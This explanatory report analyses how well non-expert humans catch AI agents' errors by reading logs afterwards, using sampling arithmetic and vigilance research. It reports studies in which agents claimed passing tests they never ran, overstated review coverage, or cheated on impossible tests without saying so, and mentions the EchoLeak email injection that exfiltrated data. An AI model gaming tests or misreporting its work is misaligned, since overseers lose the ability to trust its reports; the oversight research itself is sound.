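# After-the-fact log review by non-experts as a safety mechanism

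## What reading the log afterwards means, and the steps it depends on

After-the-fact log review is a form of supervision in which a person or system acts freely, software keeps a record, and someone reads the record later to check whether anything went wrong. Bank customers check their statements this way, and parents check the histories on their children's phones. It is now also a common way to supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The reviewer often has no training for it.

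Suppose someone gives an agent three errands before going out: buy cat food for less than $40, move a dental appointment to an afternoon next week, and cancel a streaming trial before it renews. An hour later, the agent has stopped and left the message "All three errands are done." There is also a log of the pages it opened and the buttons it pressed, with screenshots and occasional lines of reasoning. The person did not watch the agent work, so they have to decide from the message and the log whether everything went well. The payment has already gone through, and checking everything might take as long as doing the errands. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes the same situation among software developers, who hand over a task, step away, come back to a message, perhaps glance at the changes, and move on.

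A log is a stored record of events, written while a system or person acts. A trace is the log of one AI agent's run, including its steps, tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), screenshots and stated reasons. After-the-fact review means reading a log once the actions are done. A non-expert overseer is someone responsible for checking a system who has no training in how it works or in auditing. Research on oversight usually concerns people with more expertise. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), domain experts or people trained to detect AI failures typically take the role.

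Live approval happens earlier than this kind of review. The agent stops before an action and waits for a person to allow it. In automated monitoring, software reads the log and raises an alarm when an entry matches some pattern. An expert audit is broader than either. NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards agency, defines auditing as a review of an organisation's controls, for which the log is one source of evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common taxonomy in which a human is "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (intervening on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). Someone who reads the log of one finished run doesn't fit any of these roles very well.

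Users also tend to approve actions manually less often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. If nobody approves or interrupts an action, a person can only check it afterwards.

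### Five steps

For a review to stop or repair a harm, five things have to happen:

1. The log records the event truthfully.
2. Someone opens the log.
3. The reader notices the entry.
4. The reader judges it to be wrong.
5. Someone acts in time.

If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, given that the steps before it succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The review then misses roughly four bad events in ten. Making one step perfect raises the chance of success only to 0.66, but if the person opens just one log in five and the other steps stay at 0.9, it drops to 0.13.

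*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain for human oversight in general. Overseers must have the right information, detect the relevant cues, interpret them correctly, be able to act, and have a workable intervention available. The chain has no separate step for opening the log. It hardly needs one, because the paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people and trains them for. A chain for bank customers checking their statements would need that step, because nobody assigns customers to read them.

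Each step can fail in its own way. Recording can miss needed information even if nobody tampers with the log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session. A log can also go unopened for too long. NIST warned in its bulletin nearly thirty years ago that even the best audit trail is "of limited value without timely review of the logged data."

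A reviewer will find it hard to notice what matters when the log is long and the evidence is scattered. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. The choice may be reasonable, but it changes which population the analysis describes, and the evidence for it is spread across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

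To judge a log, a reviewer needs a sense of what normal activity looks like. NIST asked this of reviewers, but non-experts often lack it. Some errors are also steps the agent failed to take, so every line of the log can look fine. *HANSEL* (2026), which concerns agents that browse the web, describes an agent that reported in its summary that it had found a product meeting every constraint, although it had never applied the correct filters and had missed an option that qualified. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checking a finished agent run in a chat window judged it correctly in only 7 of 23 sessions.

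Acting in time depends on the review lag (the time between an event and someone reading about it) and on whether anyone can undo the event. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of 355,942 actions in real coding sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. This is only 0.3 percent of actions, but sessions contain so many actions that it averages about one such command for every five sessions. Even a perfect reader of the log can only limit the consequences of an irreversible command.

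### A ten-line log

The errands described at the beginning might leave a log like the one below. The user reads the first seven lines before a phone call interrupts them.

| Line | What the agent did | Harmless or bad | What the reader did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched a pet shop for cat food | Harmless | Read it, passed it |
| 2 | Put one bag in the cart, $34 | Harmless | Read it, passed it |
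| 3 | Chose "deliver every month" and paid | Bad: the user wanted one bag | Read it, passed it |
| 4 | Signed in to the dentist's site with a saved password | Harmless: the user had allowed it | Read it, flagged it |
| 5 | Listed next week's free appointments | Harmless | Read it, passed it |
| 6 | Booked Tuesday at 9:30 | Bad: the user wanted an afternoon | Read it, flagged it |
| 7 | Signed out of the dentist's site | Harmless | Read it, passed it |
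| 8 | Opened the streaming account | Harmless | Did not read it |
| 9 | Chose "pause for a month" | Bad: the user wanted to cancel | Did not read it |
| 10 | Closed the browser | Harmless | Did not read it |

Prevalence is the share of entries that are bad, here three in ten. Coverage is the share that anyone reads, here seven in ten. The hit rate is the share of bad entries read that the reader recognises. The first seven lines contained two bad entries and the reader recognised one, so the hit rate is 50 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless entries read that the reader wrongly flags. Here it is one in five, because the reader found the saved password suspicious.

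The detection rate is the share of all bad events that the whole review finds. Here it is one in three, lower than the hit rate because nobody got as far as line 9. The user goes away having fixed the appointment, with a monthly cat food delivery and a streaming trial that will start charging again. (Real logs usually have a far lower prevalence than 30 percent, which makes things harder.)

A reader who flags every line of a log has a hit rate of 100 percent, so the hit rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on overseers who check AI recommendations, therefore separates sensitivity from criterion. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells a flawed recommendation from a sound one. The criterion is how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting a recommendation. A reader who needs little evidence to reject something can catch as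 many errors as a perceptive reader, but also rejects a lot of good work.

### What the software records and what the agent reports

The agent wrote the message "All three errands are done," which does not appear in the table. Software around the agent wrote the table line by line as the actions happened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich built their study on this difference. In 5,851 sessions of developers working with coding agents, they compared the agent's final report with the log of tool calls, which the agent does not compose. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. As they point out, any summary is shorter than the work it summarises, so the omission alone proves little. More seriously, some reports made claims that the log did not support. One said "All tests pass" although the log showed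 only searches through the test files and no test run. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also finds the problem in the gap between a real action and the broader outcome that the report claims for it.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve current models on reviewing sets of files small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it gave a misleading account, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. The test was lenient, since reading a single line of a file counted as opening it. All the tasks were file reviews, and the rate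 for errands could be quite different.

Asking the agent directly may help. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's models coding tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Two of the models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, cheated 52 times and never mentioned it while working. When a later prompt asked for a final report, including anything the user should know, the models disclosed every cheat. But Smyth and colleagues had also told their agents to report how they scoped the review, and got mostly misleading answers. Neither experiment settles why the results differ. The timing of the question may matter, or it may be easier for a model to report one deliberate cheat than many files it never opened.

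The distinction is less clear in the logs that users see. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), current systems combine planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries and screenshots in a single trace. The agent writes much of this itself. One participant in the study believed a log entry saying the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the browser showed two.

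### Four purposes

People keep logs for several reasons, and a review can serve one of them well while failing at another.

Catching a single harmful event is the most demanding purpose, because all five steps have to work for that event. This is what the cat owner needs, and what most people imagine when they hear that a human will check the logs.

A reader can estimate how often things go wrong by carefully reading a random sample of runs, even though most of the bad events stay unread. Gaube and colleagues call the corresponding activity systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate data over days or weeks to prevent future harm. The reader's errors still affect the estimate. A reader who catches half of the bad events in the sample and raises no false alarms will report half the true rate, unless they know their hit rate and correct for it.

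Deterring misconduct depends on what the reviewed party believes. NIST held that users are less likely to try to bypass security rules if they know that an audit log will record their actions. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a US guide to auditing on secure computers, lists both detection and deterrence as aims of auditing. Deterrence could in principle work even if nobody ever reads the log, at least until the reviewed party finds out.

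Log review is easiest when the reader is reconstructing a known incident, because they have a reason to open the log and a fair idea of where to look. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs partly for tracing a harm back to its source. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers had already found and reported in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. It let a malicious email extract confidential data. An investigator would want the log to include the email, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs, to see how and why the agent complied. A log can be excellent for this purpose even if an ordinary reader would have almost no chance of using it to spot the next such email.

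### Why evidence about people bears on AI

Only a few experiments have given people AI traces to read, and some were very small. Each of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants. Research on parents, content moderators and workplaces can fill part of the gap, because opening, noticing and judging are all things the reader does. Someone who is busy, bored or unsure what normal looks like has the same trouble whether the entries come from a teenager, an employee or a program.

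Reviewing an AI agent's log differs from checking a bank statement or a teenager's messages in at least three ways. The log is longer and harder to take in. Each line on a bank statement describes a complete transaction, but one action in a 59-action log may make sense only alongside a file the reader hasn't opened. The agent also writes part of what the reader sees, including the summary, while a teenager may delete messages but doesn't usually write a summary of them for a parent.

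Deterrence may also work differently on models than on people. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks, and Ghosh tested whether adding one sentence to its instructions would reduce this. The model cheated on 8 tasks when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when told either that a human would read it or that "This session is recorded." It cheated on only one when given a rule against special-casing the tests (writing code to fit one particular test), with no mention of an observer. In a further experiment, Ghosh offered the model a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. A person who behaves well only because they are being recorded would be expected to switch to it, but the model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used that command line to write the cheats. The notices may therefore have worked mainly as reminders of the rule, though Ghosh's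 data cannot distinguish this from an expectation of being caught. Ghosh tested one model on small coding problems and warns that the effect may not survive further training.

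## How much reading catches: volume, sampling and rare events

Suppose an agent works for one person all day and writes 2,000 log entries of about 15 words each, or 30,000 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average. At that speed, rounded to 240, the whole log takes 125 minutes to read. Someone who spends ten minutes on it reads 2,400 words, or 160 entries, which is 8 percent of the log. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the full log would take most of them between 100 minutes and almost three hours.

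### How long real logs are

A busy coding agent could realistically produce 2,000 log entries in a day. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 75.6 million log entries from 635,886 sessions on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. That is about 119 entries per session, so 17 sessions would fill the example log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) recorded 11.6 million events in almost 18,000 sessions, or about 640 per session, so three or four sessions would fill it. The two datasets count different things (*SWE-chat* includes progress messages, for instance), and *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear what the smallest unit of an agent's work should be.

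Logs also vary in length far more than an average shows. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, the mean was 101, and the longest one percent had at least 1,438. A user could get used to logs that take a few minutes to read and then face one more than fifty times as long.

Research agents write much more. The 1,170 traces in *IdeaTrail* (2026), which follow agents developing scientific ideas, contain about 79,000 tokens each. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process; a common rule of thumb is three-quarters of an English word per token.) One trace would take about four hours to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper and generated almost 13 million tokens, or nearly 680 hours of reading. Sub-agents,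 to which the main agent had delegated work, produced 89 percent of the tokens, so a person who spent 75 hours reading everything from the main agent would cover only 11 percent of the run.

These conversions treat a log as ordinary prose, but checking a log takes longer, so eight percent coverage in ten minutes is an optimistic assumption. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators took 30 minutes to mark the errors in a trace of a general assistant task and 40 minutes for a software task. Four rounds of verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The software traces that went through verification had about 15 recorded steps each, so the first pass took nearly three minutes a step. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, needed about two hours to transcribe the record of one proposed code change by hand, so they did this for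 only 14 of the 7,581 changes in their study.

### The chance of finding something

To find a particular bad entry, a reader has to read it and recognise it as bad. If they pick entries at random, the probability of reading it is the coverage, *c*. The probability of recognising it once read is the hit rate, *h*, so the probability of finding it is *c·h*. With 8 percent coverage and a hit rate of one half, the ten-minute reader has a 4 percent chance of finding the entry (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04).

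The reader misses that entry with probability 1 − *c·h*, or 0.96. If there are *k* bad entries and the reader's success with one has no bearing on the others, the probability of missing all of them is (1 − *c·h*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *c·h*)^*k*.

With twenty bad entries, the chance of missing all of them is 0.96²⁰, or about 0.44, so the reader finds at least one 56 percent of the time. The table shows how this changes with reading time if the hit rate stays at one half.

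| Minutes of reading | Coverage | Chance of finding a single bad entry | Chance of finding at least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 10 | 8% | 4% | 56% |
| 30 | 24% | 12% | 92% |
| 60 | 48% | 24% | 99.6% |
| 125 | 100% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The last column makes the review look more effective than it is. On average, the ten-minute reader finds *k·c·h* bad entries, which is 0.8 out of twenty, and misses the other 19.2. If all twenty have the same cause, finding one may lead the reader to the rest. If they are twenty separate wrong payments, finding one lets the reader fix only that one.

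A reviewer who notices half of the bad entries they read has only a 50% chance of finding a single bad entry, even if they read the whole log. The chance is probably lower when only one entry in 2,000 is bad, because people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the reader goes through all 2,000 entries, one of which is bad. If they have a 50 percent chance of flagging the bad entry and wrongly flag 1 percent of the 1,999 harmless ones, they will average about 20 false flags and 0.5 correct ones. About one flag in 41 will be correct.

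In general, with prevalence *p* and false alarm rate *f*, a randomly chosen entry is bad and flagged with probability *p·h*, and harmless but flagged with probability (1 − *p*)·*f*. The positive predictive value is the first as a share of both:

*p·h* / (*p·h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*).

Vets have the same problem with rare diseases. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, which concerns foot-and-mouth disease, uses this formula to calculate the probability that an animal that looks infected really is.

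The ten-minute reader gets the same ratio more slowly. In 25 days they read 4,000 entries, raise about 40 false alarms and find one real problem. Each false alarm takes time to investigate, and after a few weeks of them the reader might understandably stop following up.

Raising the hit rate would improve the accuracy of flags less than cutting false alarms would. With a perfect hit rate, one flag in 21 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, while keeping the hit rate at one half, would make one flag in five correct. In practice, a stricter criterion for flagging usually lowers the hit rate as well.

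### What a clean sample proves

A reader who finds nothing wrong would like to know how much comfort to take from it. Suppose they have read *n* entries, chosen at random. Each one had a probability *p·h* of being bad and recognised, so the probability that none of them led to a flag is (1 − *p·h*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the prevalence at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

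1. Set (1 − *p·h*)^*n* = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms: *n* · ln(1 − *p·h*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p·h* is small, ln(1 − *p·h*) is close to −*p·h*, so *n·p·h* ≈ 3.
4. The bound is therefore *p* ≈ 3/(*n·h*).

With a perfect hit rate this becomes 3/*n*, which medical researchers call the rule of three. They use it when nobody in a drug trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects (*h* in the formula) and how many patients they studied (*n*).

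The ten-minute reader needs a little over six days to get through 1,000 random entries. They recognise only half of the bad entries they see, so if they flag none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(1,000 × 0.5), or 0.6 percent, on the rate of bad entries. The bound would be 0.3 percent if they recognised every bad entry. For this agent, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean twelve bad entries a day.

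A reader with a 1 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about ten entries in 1,000 and would almost never flag none, so a clean result normally means that someone looked into every flag and cleared it. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of methods for showing that herds or countries are free of an infection, describe the same assumption in cattle disease surveillance, where authorities investigate each positive test until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. The standard formula in that field for the chance of detecting an infection is 1 − (1 − *p·Se*)^*n*, where *Se*, the sensitivity of the test, corresponds to the hit rate. For 160 random entries and a prevalence of 1 percent, it gives 55 percent. The earlier formula gave 56 percent because it counts the bad entries rather than the entries read.

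Financial auditors use similar arithmetic. *AS 2315* is the audit-sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. An auditor who checks 60 items under this standard and finds no departure from the rules may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk of the true departure rate exceeding 5 percent. This is the rule of three (3/60 = 0.05), which assumes that the auditor recognises every departure. If the auditor recognised only half of them, the bound would be 10 percent.

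The standard says that auditors may overlook errors in documents they have examined, but that proper planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The amended wording of that paragraph applies from December 15, 2026. People reading their own agent's log usually have no plan and no supervisor, so they have much less reason to set *h* to one.

### Estimating a rate and finding an event

AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor who checks every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements totalling $3,000. The auditor can multiply by twenty and project a total of $60,000. The estimate is useful, but the auditor still doesn't know which of the other 950 items are wrong.

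The size of a log has almost no effect on how large a sample an auditor needs to estimate the rate of bad entries, unless the log is very small, but it greatly affects the chance of finding one particular entry. If our reader draws 1,000 random entries from six days of logs, about 12,500 entries, and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound on the rate of bad entries is 0.6 percent. If they draw the sample from a log of a million entries, the bound is still 0.6 percent, but the chance of finding a given bad entry falls from 4 percent to 0.05 percent. A company can therefore use such a sample to check whether its agents are getting worse, but the same sample would be nearly useless to a customer whose savings went to the wrong account.

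Even the rate of bad entries is hard to estimate when it is low enough. A reader who can't check their flags can correct for errors with *p* = (*share flagged* − *f*)/(*h* − *f*), where *p* is the estimated rate, *h* is the share of bad entries that get flagged, and *f* is the share of good entries that get flagged. Suppose *h* is 50 percent and *f* is 1 percent. If 1 percent of entries are bad, about 1.49 percent get flagged, and the formula returns 1 percent. But if one entry in 2,000 is bad, a sample of 1,000 produces 10.2 flags on average, compared with 10 from a log with no bad entries. Chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction, so the reader can't tell the two logs apart.

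### Reading the latest or most striking entries

All of this assumes that the reader chooses entries at random, which people rarely do without help. Someone short of time may read the end of the log, or scroll until something catches their eye. Each bad entry then has its own probability of being read, and the chance of finding at least one becomes

1 − (1 − *c*₁*h*₁)(1 − *c*₂*h*₂)…(1 − *c*ₖ*h*ₖ).

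If the agent does the banking every morning and its owner reads the last 160 entries every evening, the owner still reads 8 percent of the log. But those entries never include the payments, so the owner could read this way for years without finding a bad one.

In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students went through 1,140 failed agent runs, which averaged 156 steps, and marked the first decisive error that the agent never repaired. The median error came 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4 percent of runs it came more than 100 steps before. Reading roughly the last third of an average run would therefore reach the original error about half the time. For these runs that is better than reading a random third, but the reader could detect the other half of the errors only by noticing their consequences later on. A clean result is also no evidence about the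 part of the log that the reader always skips. AS 2315 accordingly requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, ideally from the whole period under audit.

Picking out striking entries works well if the bad entries are among them. Suppose ten of the twenty bad entries look alarming and the reader includes all ten among the 160. The reader will recognise five of them on average, and almost certainly at least one. A reader who then treats the 160 as a random sample will estimate that the log contains 125 bad entries, about six times the true number. If all twenty bad entries look ordinary, the reader will find none and may conclude that the log is clean.

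Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, wanted to know how often models had refused cybersecurity tasks. They searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases. When they read logs by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious words. A person skimming for alarming language would have missed those refusals too.

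Auditors combine both approaches. Under AS 2315, they examine every item they can't justify leaving to a sample, such as one large enough to matter by itself, and sample the rest. Suppose 40 of the agent's 2,000 entries move money. Reading all 40 takes two and a half minutes and leaves time for 120 random entries from the remaining 1,960. The chance of finding a given bad payment rises from 4 percent to 50 percent, while the chance of finding any other given bad entry falls from 4 percent to about 3 percent. Meletis and colleagues describe the equivalent for cattle, testing the animals most likely to be infected. The reader has to know beforehand which actions could do the most damage, which is fairly easy for payments but harder for something like a change to a configuration file.

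### Clusters and disguises

The formula for *k* bad entries also assumes that the entries are independent. An agent that misunderstands an instruction may make the same mistake twenty times, and a reader who sees nothing wrong with the first copy will probably see nothing wrong with the fifth. In the extreme case, the reader recognises either every copy they read or none. Their chance of finding the problem is then *h* × (1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*). This is half of the 81 percent chance of reading at least one copy, or 41 percent, compared with 56 percent if the entries were independent. More copies cannot raise it above 50 percent.

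The position of the bad entries also matters. If all twenty are next to each other and the ten-minute reader picks a random unbroken stretch of 160 entries, the stretch will include any of them only about one time in ten. When it does, the reader will probably notice several. Sampling single entries at random from across the log avoids this problem, but a single entry is hard to judge out of context. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading around an interesting moment, for example five turns before and after it, which leaves less time for the rest of the log.

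A clean sample is also less reassuring when bad entries are clustered. Suppose bad entries are concentrated in certain sessions, and the reader goes through 1,000 entries as complete sessions of 119 entries each. That gives only about eight independent observations. If the reader recognises half of the bad sessions they read, finding nothing wrong in eight sessions only rules out a share of bad sessions above 62 percent. Vets deal with this by drawing a random sample of herds and then testing a random sample of animals within each.

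A bad event may also look like ordinary work. In the worst case, the reader flags such events no more often than harmless entries, so the hit rate falls to the false alarm rate of 1 percent. If the log contains one such event, the ten-minute reader then catches it about once in 1,250 attempts. If it contains twenty, the reader catches at least one 1.6 percent of the time. A clean sample of 1,000 entries rules out only rates above 30 percent for such events. Reading more barely helps, since a person who reads the entire log will still catch a single disguised event only 1 percent of the time.

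An error can be hard to spot in a log even when nobody meant to hide it. Zhang and colleagues describe a failed run in which an agent planning a trip recorded the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later steps used the wrong figure consistently, and a budget check fixed a separate arithmetic error but not the lodging total. The students knew that every run had failed, but they often disagreed about where the failure began. When two of them marked the same run, they chose the same step 40.3 percent of the time, and in 38.1 percent of pairs their answers were more than 20 steps apart.

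Deliberate concealment is even harder to catch. The PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, an older auditing text, cites the characteristics of fraud as one reason auditors can offer reasonable but not absolute assurance. Sampling a log also can't reveal an event that the log left out. AS 2315 makes this point about company accounts, and suggests sampling shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. For an agent, the bank statement or the folder of sent emails could serve the same purpose.

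### When the discovery comes too late

Agents finish most of their work before anyone can read a log of it. Zhu and colleagues found that coding agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request, and in Baumann and colleagues' data, one turn in a thousand lasted almost an hour.

Reading the log more often shortens the review lag, even if the total amount of reading stays the same. Ten minutes a day and 70 minutes once a week both give 8 percent coverage, so the reviewer is equally likely to find a given bad entry. But the entry waits half a day on average for a daily review and three and a half days for a weekly one. The longer wait matters if the problem can do harm in the meantime.

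Suppose the agent sends $240 to the wrong person and the user cannot get it back. The ten-minute reader has a 4 percent chance of finding the transfer that evening. Finding it may keep the agent from repeating the mistake, but even an earlier review would not have saved the $240.

Now suppose the agent instead signs its owner up for a service at $20 a month, which also comes to $240 over a year. The charge creates a new log entry every month, so the reader gets a new chance to find it. At 4 percent a time, it takes 25 charges on average before they do, or about two years. If the reader cancels as soon as they notice and gets no refund, the average loss over the first year is $194. All that reading has saved $46. (It would save less if a reader who overlooks the charge in January also tends to overlook it in February.)

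Someone who reads every payment, with the same hit rate of one half, finds the charge after two months on average and loses about $40 over the year. The chance of finding the $240 transfer also rises to one half, but finding it doesn't recover the money.

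## Laboratory studies of attention when problems are rare

The calculations so far assumed that a reader recognises half of the bad entries they read, no matter how long they have been reading or how rare bad entries are. Psychologists have tested assumptions like these since the 1940s, mostly with dials and simulated X-rays. People miss more as a session goes on, but for someone who reads a log for ten minutes a day, the rarity of the problems probably matters more.

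### Watching for a long time

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why attention failed during long watches. He built a clock-like device whose hand moved in single steps and occasionally took a double step, which people had to report. Their detections fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

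*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, the share of signals people caught fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 percent to just above 50 percent after 80 to 120 minutes. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an older review of tests with simple visual signals, describes the decline as small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Such a decline would hardly affect someone who read a log for ten minutes, but someone who spent two hours reading all 2,000 entries of the example log would read most of them after it had occurred.

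The largest attempt to measure the effect is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which covers 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The 2025 review describes it in detail. For each condition, See and colleagues took the fall in sensitivity (how well people told signals from non-signals) between the first and last periods of the watch, and divided it by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions.

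The pace of events made a large difference in some tasks. When people had to compare each flash or tone with a remembered standard, the predicted fall was near zero at the slowest rates and about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. Reading 2,000 log entries in 125 minutes is 16 a minute, and a log reader can slow down. But slowing down may not make the job restful, because people rate watching for rare signals as both tedious and mentally demanding (Grier et al., 2003).

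A falling hit rate doesn't necessarily mean that people see less. They may also have adopted a stricter criterion, so that they want more evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates the two by converting the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f* into *z*-scores, which are positions on a normal curve measured in standard deviations:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

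criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Suppose a reader starts with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent. The *z*-scores are 1 and −1, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is 0. An hour later the rates have fallen to 50 percent and 2.3 percent, with *z*-scores of 0 and −2. The reader now misses half of the bad entries, but *d′* is still 2, and only the criterion, *c*, has changed, from 0 to 1.

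See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity falls in many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in most modern experiments raise almost no false alarms. If *f* starts near zero, it can barely fall, and a stricter criterion then looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures and mixed in words for other creatures, which led to more false alarms. When they compared responses to only the targets and these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the stricter criterion remained. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the literature, and a 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani found evidence of both changes, along with moments when people failed to respond. The dispute continues, and Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) support the criterion explanation in *Criterion shifts, not declines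 in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

Asking a log reader to flag doubtful entries too would recover some of the missed problems if the reader's criterion for flagging has become stricter, though it would also produce more false alarms. It would recover very few if the reader has stopped taking the entries in.

Breaks help in either case. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Noyes, in a short history of the subject, adds shorter working periods and amphetamines, though the drugs worked only for a while. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline, and took up only about a tenth of the working time. But a rest only restores a person's initial performance, which may not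 be very good when problems are rare.

### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task in which each picture stayed on the screen until they answered. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 percent when one bag in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) puts the usual miss rate at 30 to 40 percent when targets appear on 1 to 2 percent of trials.

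In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) found the effect again in 141 students who looked for a letter T among 24 similar shapes. The students' hit rate minus their false alarm rate was 56 percentage points when half the displays contained a T and 40 points when a tenth did.

Real problems can be far rarer than one in a hundred. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. The table shows their main figures, taken from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, beside those from 2005.

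| Task | How often the target appeared | Share of targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial baggage screening | 50% of bags | 7% |
| Artificial baggage screening | 10% of bags | 16% |
| Artificial baggage screening | 1% of bags | 30% |
| Baggage-screening game | Each item in more than 1% of bags | 8% |
| Baggage-screening game | Each item in less than 0.15% of bags | 73% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they don't form a single curve. The game figures refer to how often each particular item appeared, not how often a bag contained anything illegal. If log readers also tend to miss the particular problems that rarely appear, a reader who regularly catches an agent's small mistakes could still overlook the first payment to a stranger.

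Researchers usually explain the effect in two ways, both set out in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). One is that people demand more evidence before they say a target is present, so they raise fewer false alarms but also find fewer targets. The other is that they give up sooner when they haven't found anything. Peltier and Becker's data fit the second explanation. Students who spent longer on displays with no target tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes this explanation for moving displays.

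A stricter criterion can be reasonable for a reader who wants to be right as often as possible. According to signal detection theory, this reader should flag an entry only if the evidence favours "bad" by more than (1 − *p*)/*p* to one, where *p* is the prevalence of bad entries. If half of the entries are bad, the threshold is one to one, and a reader with a *d′* of 2 catches 84 percent of them. If 1 percent are bad, the threshold is 99 to one and *c* rises to ln(99)/2, or about 2.3. The same reader then judges about 99 percent of all entries correctly but catches only about 10 percent of the bad ones, which makes them almost useless as a safeguard.

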